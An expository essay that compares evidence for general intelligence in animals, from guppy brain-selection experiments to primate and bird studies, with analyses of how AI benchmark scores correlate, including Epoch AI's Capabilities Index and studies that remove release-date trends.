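A larger brain region does not necessarily make an animal better at anything. Triki, Fong and colleagues tested 48 male guppies from the fifth generation of the telencephalon lines in *Experimental mosaic brain evolution improves main executive function abilities in the guppy*. By then, the up-line fish had a 9.6% larger telencephalon and a slightly smaller optic tectum. One task tested simple learning, and the others tested executive functions, which control attention and behaviour in pursuit of a goal.

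| Task | Ability | Larger telencephalon | Smaller telencephalon |
|---|---|---|---|
| Learn which colour earns food | Simple association | 79% of fish learned | 74% of fish learned |
| Relearn after the colours swap | Flexibility | 63% of fish learned | 48% of fish learned |
| Swim round a clear barrier to reach food | Self-control | 37% of trials correct | 32% of trials correct |
| Remember where an object went out of sight | Working memory | 60% of trials correct | 49% of trials correct |

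The two lines did not differ significantly at simple association, and the up-line fish did better at everything else. In the barrier task, the main evidence is that the up-line fish improved over 11 trials while the down-line fish got worse. In the memory task, guessing would give 50%, so the down-line fish may not have been solving it. The sample is small and the difference in relearning only just reached statistical significance, but the pattern is what we would expect if the telencephalon matters for some abilities and not others.

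Later tests of the same lines support a selective effect. In *Collective decision-making under predator threat is faster in guppy shoals*, Boussard, Ahlkvist and colleagues (2025) released 121 shoals of eight fish into a Y-shaped maze with a model predator in one arm. Most of the shoal took an average of 50 seconds to reach the safe arm in the up lines and 75 seconds in the down lines, but the up-line fish were no more likely to choose that arm first. *Relative telencephalon size does not affect collective motion in the guppy* found that the lines moved as groups in much the same way in an open tank without a predator.

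The link between region and ability may also differ between species. *Executive functions and brain morphology of male and female dominant and subordinate cichlid fish* reports that fish with a smaller telencephalon did better at the barrier task. This is only a correlation, but it is the opposite of what we would expect from the guppies.

Tests of the guppies bred for whole-brain size gave mixed results. In *The benefit of evolving a larger brain*, Kotrschal, Rogell and colleagues (2013) defend their finding that large-brained females learned a task better, an interpretation that the biologists Susan Healy and Candy Rowe had disputed. But *Brain size does not predict learning strategies in a serial reversal learning test* found no effect of brain size on how 96 females approached a task in which the rewarded choice kept switching.

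Comparisons across species support a broader link between cognitive ability and brain size. In 2007, Robert Deaner and colleagues compared various brain measurements with scores of general cognitive ability for different groups of primates. The scores came from an earlier meta-analysis, which had combined results from many kinds of laboratory test into a single score for each group. Absolute brain size predicted the scores best. Brain size relative to body size did much worse, and neocortex size did no better than whole-brain size.

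The single score is also the study's main weakness, because it assumes that one dimension can describe each group of primates. The tests came from different laboratories with different methods, and great apes have both large brains and high scores, so the result depends heavily on one branch of the family tree. DeCasien, Barton and Higham, in *Understanding the human brain*, add that sharper eyesight could improve performance on many of the tests used in such comparisons. Visual structures account for roughly 35–45% of the variation in relative brain size among primates, so brain size may partly measure vision.

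In 2014, Evan MacLean and colleagues avoided the problem of mismatched tests by giving the same two self-control tasks to 567 animals from 36 species. In one, the animal had to reach food in a clear cylinder through the open end instead of bumping into the front. Species with larger brains did better overall, and absolute brain size again predicted performance better than brain size relative to body size.

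But the two tasks both require an animal to hold back an obvious movement, so they are a narrow basis for conclusions about cognition in general. *Inhibitory control in teleost fish* also describes a version of the cylinder task in which guppies, despite their small brains, performed about as well as most of the mammals and birds in MacLean's study. Only monkeys and apes did clearly better. Either brain size matters less outside mammals and birds, or the task measures something simpler than self-control.

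Food-storing birds are a better test case for a narrow ability. Clark's nutcrackers hide tens of thousands of pine seeds each autumn and dig them up over the following months. In 1995, Deborah Olson and colleagues compared their memory for places and colours with that of three species of jay. The nutcrackers did best with places but had no such advantage with colours, although a better general memory would have helped with both.

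The evidence for specialised spatial memory is somewhat stronger than the evidence that hippocampal volume accounts for it. Birds that store more food tend to have a larger hippocampus, a region important for spatial memory. Anders Brodin and Ken Lundborg found no such relation when they pooled the published data in 2003, but the relation reappeared in a reanalysis the next year that allowed for a difference between European and North American birds.

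### Is there a general factor in animals?

Nutcrackers could still have a general ability alongside their specialized one. A general factor would show up as positive correlations across many tests, either between species or between individuals of one species. The factor between species can differ from the factor within a species, because the traits that make some mice score higher than others may not be the ones that make apes score higher than mice.

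In 2017, Judith Burkart, Michèle Schubiger and Carel van Schaik reviewed both kinds of evidence and argued that general intelligence exists in other animals, especially rodents and primates. In one of the best-known mouse experiments, Louis Matzel and colleagues put 56 mice through five learning tasks and found that a single factor accounted for 38% of the variance.

The evidence they reviewed came from few species, often with small samples and few tasks. Two research groups gave chimpanzees much the same tests, and only one found a general factor. Hunger or fear could also produce positive correlations, since a frightened animal may do badly on every test. DeCasien and colleagues also object to treating a first component as general intelligence without checking that the correlations behind it are stronger than chance would produce.

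In 2020, Marc-Antoine Poirier and colleagues collected 555 correlations between cognitive abilities from studies of non-human animals. The average was only 0.185, which they considered fairly weak support for general intelligence.

The two positions are closer than they sound. If every pair of five tests has a correlation r, the first principal component explains (1 + 4r)/5 of the variance. An r of 0.185 gives 35%, not far from the figure for Matzel's mice, while uncorrelated tests would give 20%. So "35% of the variance" and "an average correlation of 0.185" can describe the same modest pattern.

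Poirier's average probably understates the correlation between abilities, because animal tests are noisy. If half the variance in every score were noise, a correlation of 0.37 between the abilities would appear as 0.185 between the scores. Nobody knows the right correction for such a mixed set of tests, but even with a correlation of 0.37, abilities could still vary largely independently.

### How a general factor can arise without a general ability

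Human test scores show the pattern much more clearly. In a varied set of tests, the first factor usually explains 40–50% of the variance.

Charles Spearman, who first described the pattern in 1904, thought that a single ability contributed to every test. He supported this with a mathematical prediction. If the correlation between two tests is the product of their loadings, then for any four tests A, B, C and D, the AB correlation times the CD correlation equals AC times BD and AD times BC, because each product contains all four loadings. Real scores came fairly close to this, and Spearman took it as evidence for a single ability.

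Godfrey Thomson showed in 1916, at first by throwing dice, that scores could follow the same rule even without a general ability. Suppose the mind contains 100 small processes, such as recognising a shape or keeping a number in memory. People differ in the strength of each process, and strength in one is unrelated to strength in any other. A person's score on a test is the total strength of the processes it uses. Tests A, B, C and D use 80, 50, 40 and 20 processes, picked at random.

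Test A uses 80% of all the processes, so on average it uses 40 of the 50 that test B uses. If every process varies equally between people, the correlation between two tests is the number of processes they share divided by the square root of the product of the numbers each test uses. For A and B, it is 40/√(80 × 50), or 0.63.

| Tests | Processes shared | Correlation |
|---|---|---|
| A and B | 40 | 0.63 |
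| A and C | 32 | 0.57 |
| A and D | 16 | 0.40 |
| B and C | 20 | 0.45 |
| B and D | 10 | 0.32 |
| C and D | 8 | 0.28 |

Every correlation is positive, and the first principal component explains 59% of the variance. Spearman's rule also holds, because 0.63 × 0.28, 0.57 × 0.32 and 0.40 × 0.45 all equal about 0.18. A single-factor model fits these correlations exactly, with loadings of 0.89, 0.71, 0.63 and 0.45. Each loading is the square root of the share of processes that the test uses. Yet the factor doesn't correspond to any single ability. People get high factor scores because many of their 100 processes happen to be strong.

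Training could in principle distinguish the two accounts, because strengthening a process that only A and B use would leave scores on C and D unchanged. That experiment is hard to run because Thomson's account doesn't identify the processes. Random picking is also unrealistic, since two vocabulary tests share more processes than a vocabulary test and a puzzle do. This overlap helps to explain why similar tests form clusters within the general pattern.

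In 2006, Han van der Maas and colleagues proposed that abilities start out unrelated and become correlated because they help one another grow. A child with a large vocabulary can follow more explanations and so gets better at reasoning, and better reasoning helps the child to work out new words. In a simplified version with two abilities, growth ends at

vocabulary = K₁ + M × reasoning

reasoning = K₂ + M × vocabulary

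where K₁ and K₂ are the levels each ability would reach alone, and M is the strength of the help. Take a child with K₁ = 10, K₂ = 5 and M = 0.2. Vocabulary ends at about 11.5 and reasoning at about 7.3, so the child's strength in one has raised the other. Across many children whose K₁ and K₂ are unrelated and vary equally, the final abilities have a correlation of 2M/(1 + M²), or 0.38.

Van der Maas and colleagues call this mutualism, a term ecologists use for species that benefit each other. It predicts that people who start with a better vocabulary will gain more in reasoning, and vice versa. In 2017, Rogier Kievit and colleagues tested 785 people aged 14 to 25 twice and found this pattern. Two rounds of testing can't rule out an outside influence on both abilities, such as a good school, but we wouldn't expect that pattern of gains from a fixed general ability alone.

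In 2016, Kristof Kovacs and Andrew Conway published process overlap theory, which is more specific than Thomson's account about what tests share. They proposed that many different tests use the same executive processes, such as controlling attention, along with others specific to words, numbers or shapes. A weak executive process can limit performance however strong the specific ones are. Suppose a person succeeds at the executive part of a problem 50% of the time and the verbal part 90% of the time, and solving it requires both. The chance of solving it is 0.5 × 0.9, or 45%. Perfect verbal skill would raise that only to 50%, while raising executive success to 90% would raise it to 81%.

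This would explain why tests that demand a lot of working memory tend to load highly on the general factor. The guppy results show a similar pattern, since guppies with one enlarged region did better on several executive tasks but not on simple association. However, three tasks in one species are far too few to test a theory of human intelligence, and the experiment didn't measure the underlying processes.

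Schooling provides more direct evidence. In 2015, Stuart Ritchie, Timothy Bates and Ian Deary studied 1,091 Scottish people who had taken an intelligence test at 11 and took a larger set of tests at about 70. Those with more schooling scored higher in old age than their childhood scores predicted. A model in which education improved particular skills fitted the results better than one in which it raised the general factor. This suggests that some test scores can improve without the general factor rising, although the researchers did not assign anyone to stay in school, so other differences between people may have contributed.

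## How strongly do AI test scores rise together?

Epoch AI's Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) rates each AI model's general strength with a single number. That number is useful only if scores on different benchmarks rise together. AI benchmark scores do rise together, more closely than people's scores on intelligence tests, but this is partly due to which models and tests are chosen.

### One scale for many tests

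A benchmark can't rank models that all get everything right or all get everything wrong. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) points out that OpenAI's GPT-1 and GPT-2 would both score 0% on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, although GPT-2 was much more capable. OpenAI's later models o1 and o3 would both do very well on WinoGrande, where a model picks the word that completes a sentence. The paper therefore combines 38 benchmarks of different difficulty into one scale, and Epoch AI now publishes an updated version as the ECI.

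The method comes from educational testing, where examiners use it to compare students who sat different exams. Each model gets one number, its capability, which is its ECI. Each benchmark gets two, a difficulty and a slope. The predicted score is

score = 1 / (1 + exp(−slope × (capability − difficulty)))

A model whose capability equals the benchmark's difficulty should score 50%. The slope determines how quickly the predicted score changes on either side of that point.

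WeirdML is a benchmark in which models write machine-learning programs for unusual data. Epoch AI's *Methodology* gives it a difficulty of 145.4 and a slope of 0.08. A model with an ECI of 150 is 4.6 points above that difficulty, so its predicted score is 1/(1 + exp(−0.08 × 4.6)), or 59%. ARC-AGI, a set of visual puzzles, has the same difficulty but a slope of 0.21, so the same model should score 72% on it. Going from 20% to 80% takes about 35 ECI points on WeirdML but only 13 on ARC-AGI. At an ECI of 170, a model should score 88% on WeirdML and 99% on ARC-AGI, so ARC-AGI can no longer distinguish it from stronger models.

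Nobody can measure capability or difficulty directly, so Epoch AI estimates all the capabilities, difficulties and slopes at once by looking for values that would make the known scores likely. This works because some models have scores on several of the same tests.

Suppose an old model has taken only an easy test, a new model has taken only a hard one, and a third model has taken both. If both tests have a slope of 0.1, a score of 73% puts a model 10 points above the test's difficulty, 88% puts it 20 points above, and 27% puts it 10 points below. The third model scores 88% on the easy test and 27% on the hard one, so the hard test is 30 points harder. The old and new models each score 73% on the test they took, so each is 10 points above that test's difficulty. The new model is therefore 30 points stronger, although the two have no test in common.

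The link's accuracy depends on the third model's scores. If its developer had trained it specifically for the easy test, and it would have scored 73% without that training, the real gap would be 20 points. Real data contain many such links, which limits the effect of any one bad link, but most of the possible scores are missing. Ho and colleagues had 1,324 scores for 179 models, about a fifth of the possible model-test combinations. According to Epoch AI's *Overview*, the current index uses 41 benchmarks and includes only models with at least four scores between 10% and 90%.

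The formula uses only the difference between capability and difficulty, so its predictions would not change if we added 100 to every capability and difficulty score, or if we doubled every score and halved every slope. Epoch AI therefore sets the scale by fixing the scores of two models, with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in June 2024, at 130 and GPT-5, which OpenAI released in August 2025, at 150. Because the zero point is arbitrary, an ECI of 75 does not mean half the ability of an ECI of 150.

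Epoch AI says that, in theory, a 10-point rise on the index is equally impressive anywhere on the scale. That would give different tests a common scale, which percentage scores don't provide, but it assumes that every benchmark's scores follow the same S-shaped curve. If the true curves have other shapes, the index could overstate progress in some periods and understate it in others.

### The leading models

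Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 set an ECI record of 174 in November 2026, according to Epoch AI's newsletter of 11 November. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra roughly matched it a few days later. A record ECI doesn't mean a model can do any particular job. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) gave these two models and four others real tasks from Epoch AI's work, and none met the standard Epoch AI expects of its employees.

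Epoch AI fitted a straight line to the models that led the index when they came out. The top score has risen by 14 points a year since September 2024, when OpenAI released the first reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. Among non-reasoning models, the top score rose by 6 points a year from GPT-4 in 2023 to GPT-4.5 in early 2025. The newer trend, fitted to scores from before September 2026, predicted a top score of about 168 for mid-November, with a 90% interval of 164.5 to 174. Claude Fable 5.2 scored at the very top of that range.

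Differences of a few points between leading models mean little. In the September data, Claude Fable 5 scored 162.5, GPT-5.5 Pro 161.7 and Claude Opus 5 161.6, each with a 90% interval about six points wide. Scores can also change when Epoch AI adds new results and recalculates them all. GPT-6 Astra's score was 166 in one Epoch AI article and 169 in the November newsletter.

Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* also splits the index by subject. GPT-6 Astra scored 170 on mathematics but only 164 on software engineering. A score of 170 on mathematics means that it did as well there as a typical model with an overall ECI of 170. Claude Fable 5.1 was two points behind it overall but three points ahead on software engineering. The six-point gap between GPT-6 Astra's two scores equals about five months of progress at the recent rate. That is small compared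 with the change since 2023, but it could matter a good deal to someone choosing between two models released in the same month.

### How well does one number fit?

Ho and colleagues write that a single number can't cleanly capture a model's abilities. They used one because it was the simplest method and they wanted to see whether it would be informative. The single number explained an average of 71% of the variance on benchmarks with more than 25 scores, and an average of 81% on those with more than 40. It had been fitted to these same scores, which makes them easier to predict than scores on a new test.

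Ho and colleagues also tested whether their combined capability scale could predict a measure that wasn't used to build it. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, estimates each model's time horizon, which is how long a task would take a human if the model can complete it at a given success rate. Ho and colleagues fitted a line from capability to the logarithm of the time horizon using about 60% of METR's models, and tested it on the rest. The combined scale explained 85% of the variance. GPQA Diamond, a benchmark of difficult science questions, explained 75% on its own, and the median for the 18 benchmarks with enough data was 62%. FrontierMath reached 97%, but only about ten models had both measurements. The combined scale therefore predicted time horizons better than most single benchmarks did. However, METR's tasks are mostly about software, as are several of the benchmarks,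 so the scale was predicting performance on fairly similar tasks.

The scores can also be misleading. Some come from developers' own reports, which may omit unflattering results, so Epoch AI also runs its own tests and collects scores from independent leaderboards. Developers can also train models to do well on particular benchmarks. Epoch AI sees some evidence that this is more common among open-weight models, which anyone can download, so their overall scores may be too high. A bigger concern for safety is that a highly specialised model can have a low ECI and still be very capable in its own field.

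### Correlations between pairs of tests

The index rests on a simpler finding. Epoch AI ranked models on each of 17 benchmarks and calculated the rank correlation for every pair, using the models that had taken both. The median was 0.73. It was 0.79 for benchmarks in the same category, such as two mathematics tests, and 0.68 for benchmarks in different categories. (Epoch AI's notes on its analysis give those two figures the other way round. That must be a slip, since its summary describes the correlations across categories as "nearly as high" as those within them.)

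Some pairs had as few as five models in common. With five models, swapping two neighbours in one ranking lowers a perfect correlation to 0.9, and swapping the first and last lowers it to −0.6, so the figures for individual pairs are rough. Correlations between each benchmark and the ECI are higher, with a median of 0.90 and a minimum of 0.46, but this is partly circular because the ECI includes those benchmarks.

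As with the four invented models, a wide span of release dates inflates these correlations, sometimes by a lot. Suppose that models' skills at mathematics and coding both rise by 14 points a year, and that each skill typically departs from this trend by 5 points, independently of the other. Among models released evenly over one year, the trend produces a variance of 14²/12, or about 16, and the departures produce 5², or 25. The correlation between the two skills is therefore 16/(16 + 25), or about 0.40. Over three years, the variance from the trend is 42²/12, or 147, which raises the correlation to 147/(147 + 25), or about 0.85, even though the departures are still independent.

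Epoch AI's benchmarks differ widely in the range of model release dates they cover. METR's time horizon scores run from GPT-2 XL in 2019 to Claude Opus 4.5 in 2025, whereas Fiction.liveBench, a test of understanding long stories, covers only models released since December 2024. A developer therefore can't infer from a correlation of 0.73 how closely two skills go together among this year's models.

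### One dimension or three?

Several groups tried to measure how many dimensions AI test scores have before the ECI existed. *Revealing the structure of language model capabilities* (Burnell, Hao and colleagues, 2023) analysed the scores of 29 models on 27 tasks from HELM, a public collection of test results. The correlations between tasks were mostly positive and averaged 0.56. The researchers concluded that three factors, which they called comprehension, language modelling and reasoning, described the scores best and together explained 82% of the variance.

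The language-modelling tasks measure how well a model predicts text, which is essentially the quantity that Pachocki proposed for comparing models. The language-modelling factor had a correlation of only 0.22 with reasoning, with a 95% interval from −0.14 to 0.53, so there may be no relation. Models with further training in following instructions tended to be worse at predicting text and better at reasoning. This supports Kaplan's objection that later training can weaken the link between a model's skills and its perplexity. But the sample was small, the factor model fitted it poorly, and the language models are now very old. A second analysis, using a method better suited to small samples, found much the same three factors.

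In 2024, Ilić and Gignac analysed a much larger set of models in *Evidence of interrelated cognitive-like capabilities in large language models*. They started with 3,862 models from Hugging Face, a website where people share models, and had 591 left after removing near-duplicates. The correlations between their 12 tests were all positive and averaged 0.73, compared with 0.45 to 0.50 for people. A general factor explained 66% of the variance in scores, compared with 40–50% for people.

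The comparison with people is slightly unfair, partly because half of the AI tests had hundreds or thousands of questions, which reduces the noise that lowers correlations. When Ilić and Gignac used only the six shortest tests, the average correlation fell to 0.63. The AI tests were also similar to one another. None tested spatial ability, and three tests of different kinds of factual knowledge had correlations of 0.98 or 0.99 with one another. But the verbal parts of a standard human intelligence test are also similar, and their average correlation is only 0.55 to 0.60.

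Many models on Hugging Face share ancestry, as monkey species do, because they are modified versions of a few well-known models. Ilić and Gignac filtered them partly by how similar their names were, but two models with different names can still share nearly all of their training. The 591 models therefore provide fewer than 591 independent pieces of evidence.

*Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance* (Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto, 2024) covers 77 models that had only been pre-trained. They came from 21 families, each a set of models that one developer built in much the same way at different sizes. The first principal component of the models' scores on eight benchmarks explained nearly 80% of the variance. The second emphasised mathematics and coding, the third mainly reflected programming, and the three together explained about 97%.

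Within each family, the first component rose almost linearly with the logarithm of training computation. The lines differed between families because some developers got more ability from the same amount of computation. These separate lines resemble what biologists call grades. We would expect a large first component, since the sample deliberately included small and large models from most families.

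The second and third components account for only about 17% of the variance, but they were still useful. Ruan and colleagues used ordinary benchmarks and weaker models to accurately predict how well GPT-4 would do as an agent, carrying out tasks that take many steps. Programming skill mattered most in these predictions.

These studies report different numbers of dimensions, but their data are more alike than those numbers suggest. The first component explains at least 58% of the variance in the tasks that Burnell and colleagues used and at least 75% in the tests that Ilić and Gignac used. As with the animal tests, I calculated these minimums from the average correlation r, using (1 + (n − 1)r)/n for n tests.

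| Study | Models | Tests | First component explains | Researchers' description |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Burnell and colleagues | 29 | 27 | At least 58% | Three factors |
| Ilić and Gignac | 591 | 12 | At least 75% | One general factor and a smaller one |
| Ruan and colleagues | 77 | 8 | Nearly 80% | Three components |

In all three sets of scores, one dimension accounts for a large share of the variation, and that share was lowest in the study with the most varied tasks. The studies differ mainly in how much attention the researchers paid to the other dimensions.

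### Do different tests measure different things?

Scores on a "reasoning" test and a "knowledge" test may rise together because the two abilities do, or because the tests measure much the same thing under different names. Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026), in *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, examined the second possibility by giving 53 models 17 benchmarks of capabilities and 39 of safety, such as whether a model refuses harmful requests. They labelled each benchmark with the concept its designers said it measured. If the labels are meaningful, two reasoning benchmarks should rank models more similarly than a reasoning benchmark and a knowledge benchmark do.

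Desai and colleagues set aside eight benchmarks that were too easy to separate the models or had formatting problems. Among the rest, they found that benchmarks with different capability labels often had correlations as high as those with the same label, except for summarisation.

They checked this using answers to individual questions. For each pair of benchmarks, they hid a fifth of the answers and predicted them twice, once assuming that each model had a single ability for both benchmarks and once assuming that it had a separate ability for each. They scored the predictions on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Using separate abilities improved the score by only 0.011 when one benchmark tested reasoning and the other knowledge, and by 0.016 when both tested reasoning. On this evidence, reasoning benchmarks differ from knowledge benchmarks no more than they differ from each other.

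Safety benchmarks that were labelled as testing the same thing, such as refusal, bias or recognising unsafe content, often had correlations near or below zero with each other. Desai and colleagues don't take this as proof that the tests are bad, because a concept like bias may have many separate parts. Either way, a model that does well on one bias test may do badly on another.

The way a test is scored also affects its correlations with other tests. Benchmarks with the same format, such as multiple choice or free answers graded by another AI model, tended to rank models similarly. Having the same format predicted the correlation between two benchmarks better than testing the same concept did. For example, one multiple-choice refusal test grouped with other multiple-choice tests instead of with the other refusal tests.

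BBQ, a well-known test of social bias, shows that a benchmark can be mislabeled. In one question, Maria and John often go to the gym together, and the model must say who is strong. The correct response is that the question can't be answered. A biased model might choose John, but so might an unbiased model that reasons badly. BBQ's accuracy scores correlate more closely with reasoning benchmarks than with other bias benchmarks, and Burnell and colleagues also found that BBQ belonged with their reasoning factor. BBQ is often the only bias benchmark that companies report for a new model, so a company that improved only its model's reasoning could appear to have reduced the model's bias.

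The results held separately for models released before and after October 2024, so they are not specific to one generation. However, Desai and colleagues did not first remove the general dimension that all the tests share. Removing it might make reasoning and knowledge look more distinct.

Correlations between benchmarks therefore depend on how the tests are designed as well as on what the models can do. Scores on a multiple-choice virology exam might track a general score closely because both require reading and recalling facts, even if skill at fixing a failed laboratory experiment does not track it closely. A weak correlation could be equally misleading if only the virology test were graded by another AI model. Desai and colleagues adapted their approach from Donald Campbell and Donald Fiske, who in 1959 suggested that psychologists could separate the effects of ability and test method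 by measuring each ability with several methods and using each method on several abilities.

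## What differences between AI models remain once overall progress is removed?

AI models' scores on different tests correlate partly because newer models beat older ones at nearly everything. To find out whether the scores also correlate for other reasons, researchers estimate how much of each score reflects the model's release date, subtract that amount, and check whether the remainders still correlate.

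The four invented models, A to D, show how much difference removing overall progress can make. They came out a year apart, and their coding and virology scores had a correlation of 0.85. The best-fit straight line for coding scores rises 10 points a year, from 32.5 for model A to 62.5 for model D, and the line for virology rises 2.8 points a year, from 10.8 to 19.2. Subtracting these lines from the actual scores leaves the following residuals.

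| Model | Coding residual | Virology residual | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | +2.5 | −0.8 | −2 |
| B | −2.5 | +2.4 | −6 |
| C | −2.5 | −2.4 | +6 |
| D | +2.5 | +0.8 | +2 |

The products add up to zero, so the correlation between the residuals is zero. A model that was good at coding for its year was no more likely than the others to be good at virology for its year, and the whole correlation of 0.85 came from the trend.

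Subtracting the trend across release dates also removes the effects of real shared causes. If developers use more computing power every year and this improves every skill, that improvement will be part of the trend. The remaining differences can only show whether a model that is ahead of its contemporaries in one skill is usually ahead of them in others.

### How much of the general factor is a trend?

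*One Capability or Many?* (Zhu, 2026) uses the scores of 421 model configurations on 12 benchmarks. The scores come from Artificial Analysis, a company that tests all the models itself under the same conditions. A configuration is one model at one reasoning-effort setting, so a model can appear several times. The main results use only the 96 configurations that had scores on all 12 benchmarks.

All pairs of benchmarks were positively correlated, with an average correlation of 0.79. Zhu described the scores with three factors, the first of which accounted for 74.5% of the variance the benchmarks share. Release date explained about half of the variation in that factor. After Zhu subtracted a straight-line date trend from every benchmark, the first factor's share fell to 59.6%.

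The size of that fall is very uncertain. The 95% interval runs from a rise of 5.3 percentage points to a fall of 32.7, so these data alone can't rule out that there was no fall. When Zhu kept only one configuration of each model, which left 89 models, the first factor started at about 90% and fell by 24 points. In the main sample, parallel analysis found only one factor stronger than chance, both before and after the adjustment.

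Kearns (2025), in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, made a similar adjustment for model size. He used 4,395 openly available models and 19 tasks from BIG-Bench Hard, a collection of reasoning problems such as detecting sarcasm and keeping track of shuffled objects. For each task, he fitted an S-shaped curve that predicted a model's score from its number of parameters, then subtracted the prediction from the actual score. Size explained 52% of the variance in scores on one task but 12% on another. Subtracting the predictions lowered the average rank correlation between tasks from 0.64 to 0.48 and made a few of the correlations slightly negative.

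Krakauer (2026), in *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, subtracted release-date trends from the scores of 19 models on five benchmarks of knowledge, mathematics, science and coding. The first principal component's share of the variance fell from 90% to 77%, and the correlations between all ten pairs of benchmarks remained positive, averaging 0.71.

| Study | Scores | What it subtracted | Measure | Before | After |
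|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zhu | 96 configurations, 12 benchmarks | Release date | First factor's share of common variance | 74.5% | 59.6% |
| Kearns | 4,395 models, 19 tasks | Model size | Average rank correlation | 0.64 | 0.48 |
| Krakauer | 19 models, 5 benchmarks | Release date | First component's share of total variance | 90% | 77% |

In all three sets of scores, a general dimension remained but was weaker. It would still help predict a particular skill, though with much larger errors. One score explains about half the variance in another when their correlation is 0.71, and about a quarter when it is 0.48.

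None of these adjustments fully removes overall progress. Developers often release a small, cheap model and a large, expensive one in the same month, and the large one is better at most things. Subtracting a date trend leaves that difference in place, while subtracting size leaves in year-to-year improvements in data and training methods. Some of the remaining correlation therefore probably reflects general differences in how much developers put into each model. Zhu subtracted both date and training computation, but only 58 configurations had the necessary figures, and the first factor's share fell by less than with date alone.

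Kearns thinks the dominant factor in such studies is largely a stand-in for model size. In his data, one factor explained 72% of the common variance before he allowed for size, and it correlated moderately with size. His preferred statistical model, which includes size, has three main factors with shares of 41%, 36% and 14%. But almost the same three factors appeared when he left size out and only corrected the scores for guessing and for levelling off near the top, so the correction seems to have broken up the dominant factor. In Zhu's data, a similar correction for levelling off instead raised the first factor's share to about 92%. A general factor's share depends partly on how researchers process the scores, so a difference of a few points between studies means little.

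*Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* (2026) gives another reason to treat overall progress as one dimension. It analysed scores from the public leaderboard that Kearns used, and looked at the highest value models reached on each principal component with a given amount of training computation. The highest value rose clearly with computation for the first component, but was almost flat for the second and third. On this evidence, more computation makes models better in general but doesn't push them towards any of the smaller specialities. Those must come mainly from other choices, such as what data a developer uses.

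### Do the smaller dimensions help with prediction?

A dimension can be too small to distinguish from chance in a sample of 96 and still improve predictions. Zhu tested this with the four benchmarks that imitate paid work or require many steps with software tools, such as handling requests from a bank's customers. He predicted the scores on each of the four from the other eleven benchmarks, and tested the predictions on configurations he had not used to fit them.

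A simple average of the other scores explained 77% of the variance in the hidden scores, and using three factors raised this to 81%. The improvement is small but unlikely to be due to chance, and it was clear for three of the four benchmarks individually. The three factors also did better on seven of the other eight benchmarks, so the extra information was not specific to paid work.

That result came from linear methods, which predict a score by adding up weighted values of the others. Tree-based methods, which sort models by a series of yes-or-no questions about their scores, predicted better from the simple average. They were less accurate than the linear methods with either kind of input, though 96 configurations may be too few for tree-based methods. The advantage of several factors over one index therefore holds for the best predictors Zhu tried, but it isn't robust.

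These predictions also had two advantages that a safety team might lack. First, Zhu made them from the original scores, with the date trend still in place, and release timing and scale alone explained 46% of the variance. Second, the hidden benchmarks were similar to others among the eleven. For example, one hidden benchmark tests the use of a computer's command line, and a harder version of it stayed visible. Zhu did not try hiding all four work benchmarks at once, which would be a harder trial. A new test of laboratory skill might not be similar to any of the usual benchmarks.

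### What distinguishes one developer's models?

Epoch AI found that some of the differences between models that remain after accounting for general capability correlate with who developed them. It ran a principal component analysis on the scores behind the ECI, using benchmarks created since 2023 and models with at least eight scores. The first component explained about half the variance and gave positive weight to every benchmark. The second component was about as large as random data might produce, but it had a recognisable pattern.

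Models with high values on this component did better than expected at working in a simulated company, operating a computer and building factories in the video game *Factorio*. They did worse than expected at understanding videos and solving the hardest mathematics problems. The five models with the highest values were all Anthropic's Claude models, and the five with the lowest were all from OpenAI. In the electric fish, a small component also separated a recognisable group from the rest.

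Most models lacked scores on some benchmarks, so Epoch AI filled each gap with a weighted average of scores from the five most similar models. This could make models that were already alike look more alike than they are. Later results pointed the same way, which is a reason not to ignore the component despite its borderline size and the filled gaps.

Epoch AI's *Claude overperforms at software engineering and underperforms at math* (2026) compared Claude models' general ECI scores with their separate scores for software engineering and math. In most generations, the models did better on software engineering than their general scores implied. They did worse on math, but that gap seemed to be narrowing, since the math scores of Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.7 were within a point of their general scores.

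Epoch AI's *Domain-specific ECI* calculates these subject scores by keeping each benchmark's difficulty and slope from the general index and re-estimating the model's capability from its results in one subject. A model needs results on only two benchmarks in a subject to get a score, so some scores rest on very few results. The general ECI includes the software and mathematics benchmarks, which makes the gaps look smaller than they would if Epoch AI compared each subject with the remaining benchmarks.

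*Strategic Competition and Convergence in LLM Leaderboards* (Raman, Fang and Chen, 2026) studied a wider set of developers, using data from LM Arena, where people vote on which of two models gave the better answer, and OpenRouter, a service through which customers use models from many companies. Developers improved most in the categories where they trailed their competitors, but they kept some of their own strengths. The number of models competing near the top also grew. Models can therefore become closer in general strength while still differing in what they do best.

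Raman and colleagues explain this with a model in which developers choose how much to invest in each skill to beat their rivals. In one example, two developers compete on two skills, and each gets four times as much from investing in its speciality as from investing the same amount in the other skill. One stable outcome is that each invests only in its speciality, because neither would gain by changing its plan alone.

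In another example, the two developers have very different ways of turning investment into skill, but the leaderboard gives one skill almost twice the weight of the other. Both developers concentrate on that skill, so their models have nearly the same balance of strengths. Similar scores are therefore weak evidence that two models work alike or had similar training.

### Four dimensions instead of one

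Comparing models with people makes the limits of a single scale more obvious. Most people find the visual puzzles in ARC-AGI fairly easy but do little better than chance on GPQA's science questions, while many models show the opposite pattern. A single score for each test-taker cannot represent this, because whoever had the higher score would be expected to do better on both tests.

People and models may also find different parts of the same test difficult. Haznitrama, Ardi and Oh (2026), in *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities*, confirmed that the scores of 156 models on ten ordinary benchmarks shared a general factor, then gave ten models tests that psychologists use with people. In one, the player searches boxes for hidden tokens and must avoid boxes that can't contain one. Eleven people averaged 0.90 out of 1, and 0.98 when they could see a record of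 their earlier moves, so their main difficulty was remembering. The models always had the record, but several scored near zero on the hardest version with images. In one comparison, OpenAI's GPT-5 improved from 0.63 to 0.99 when the researchers added text that repeated what the image showed.

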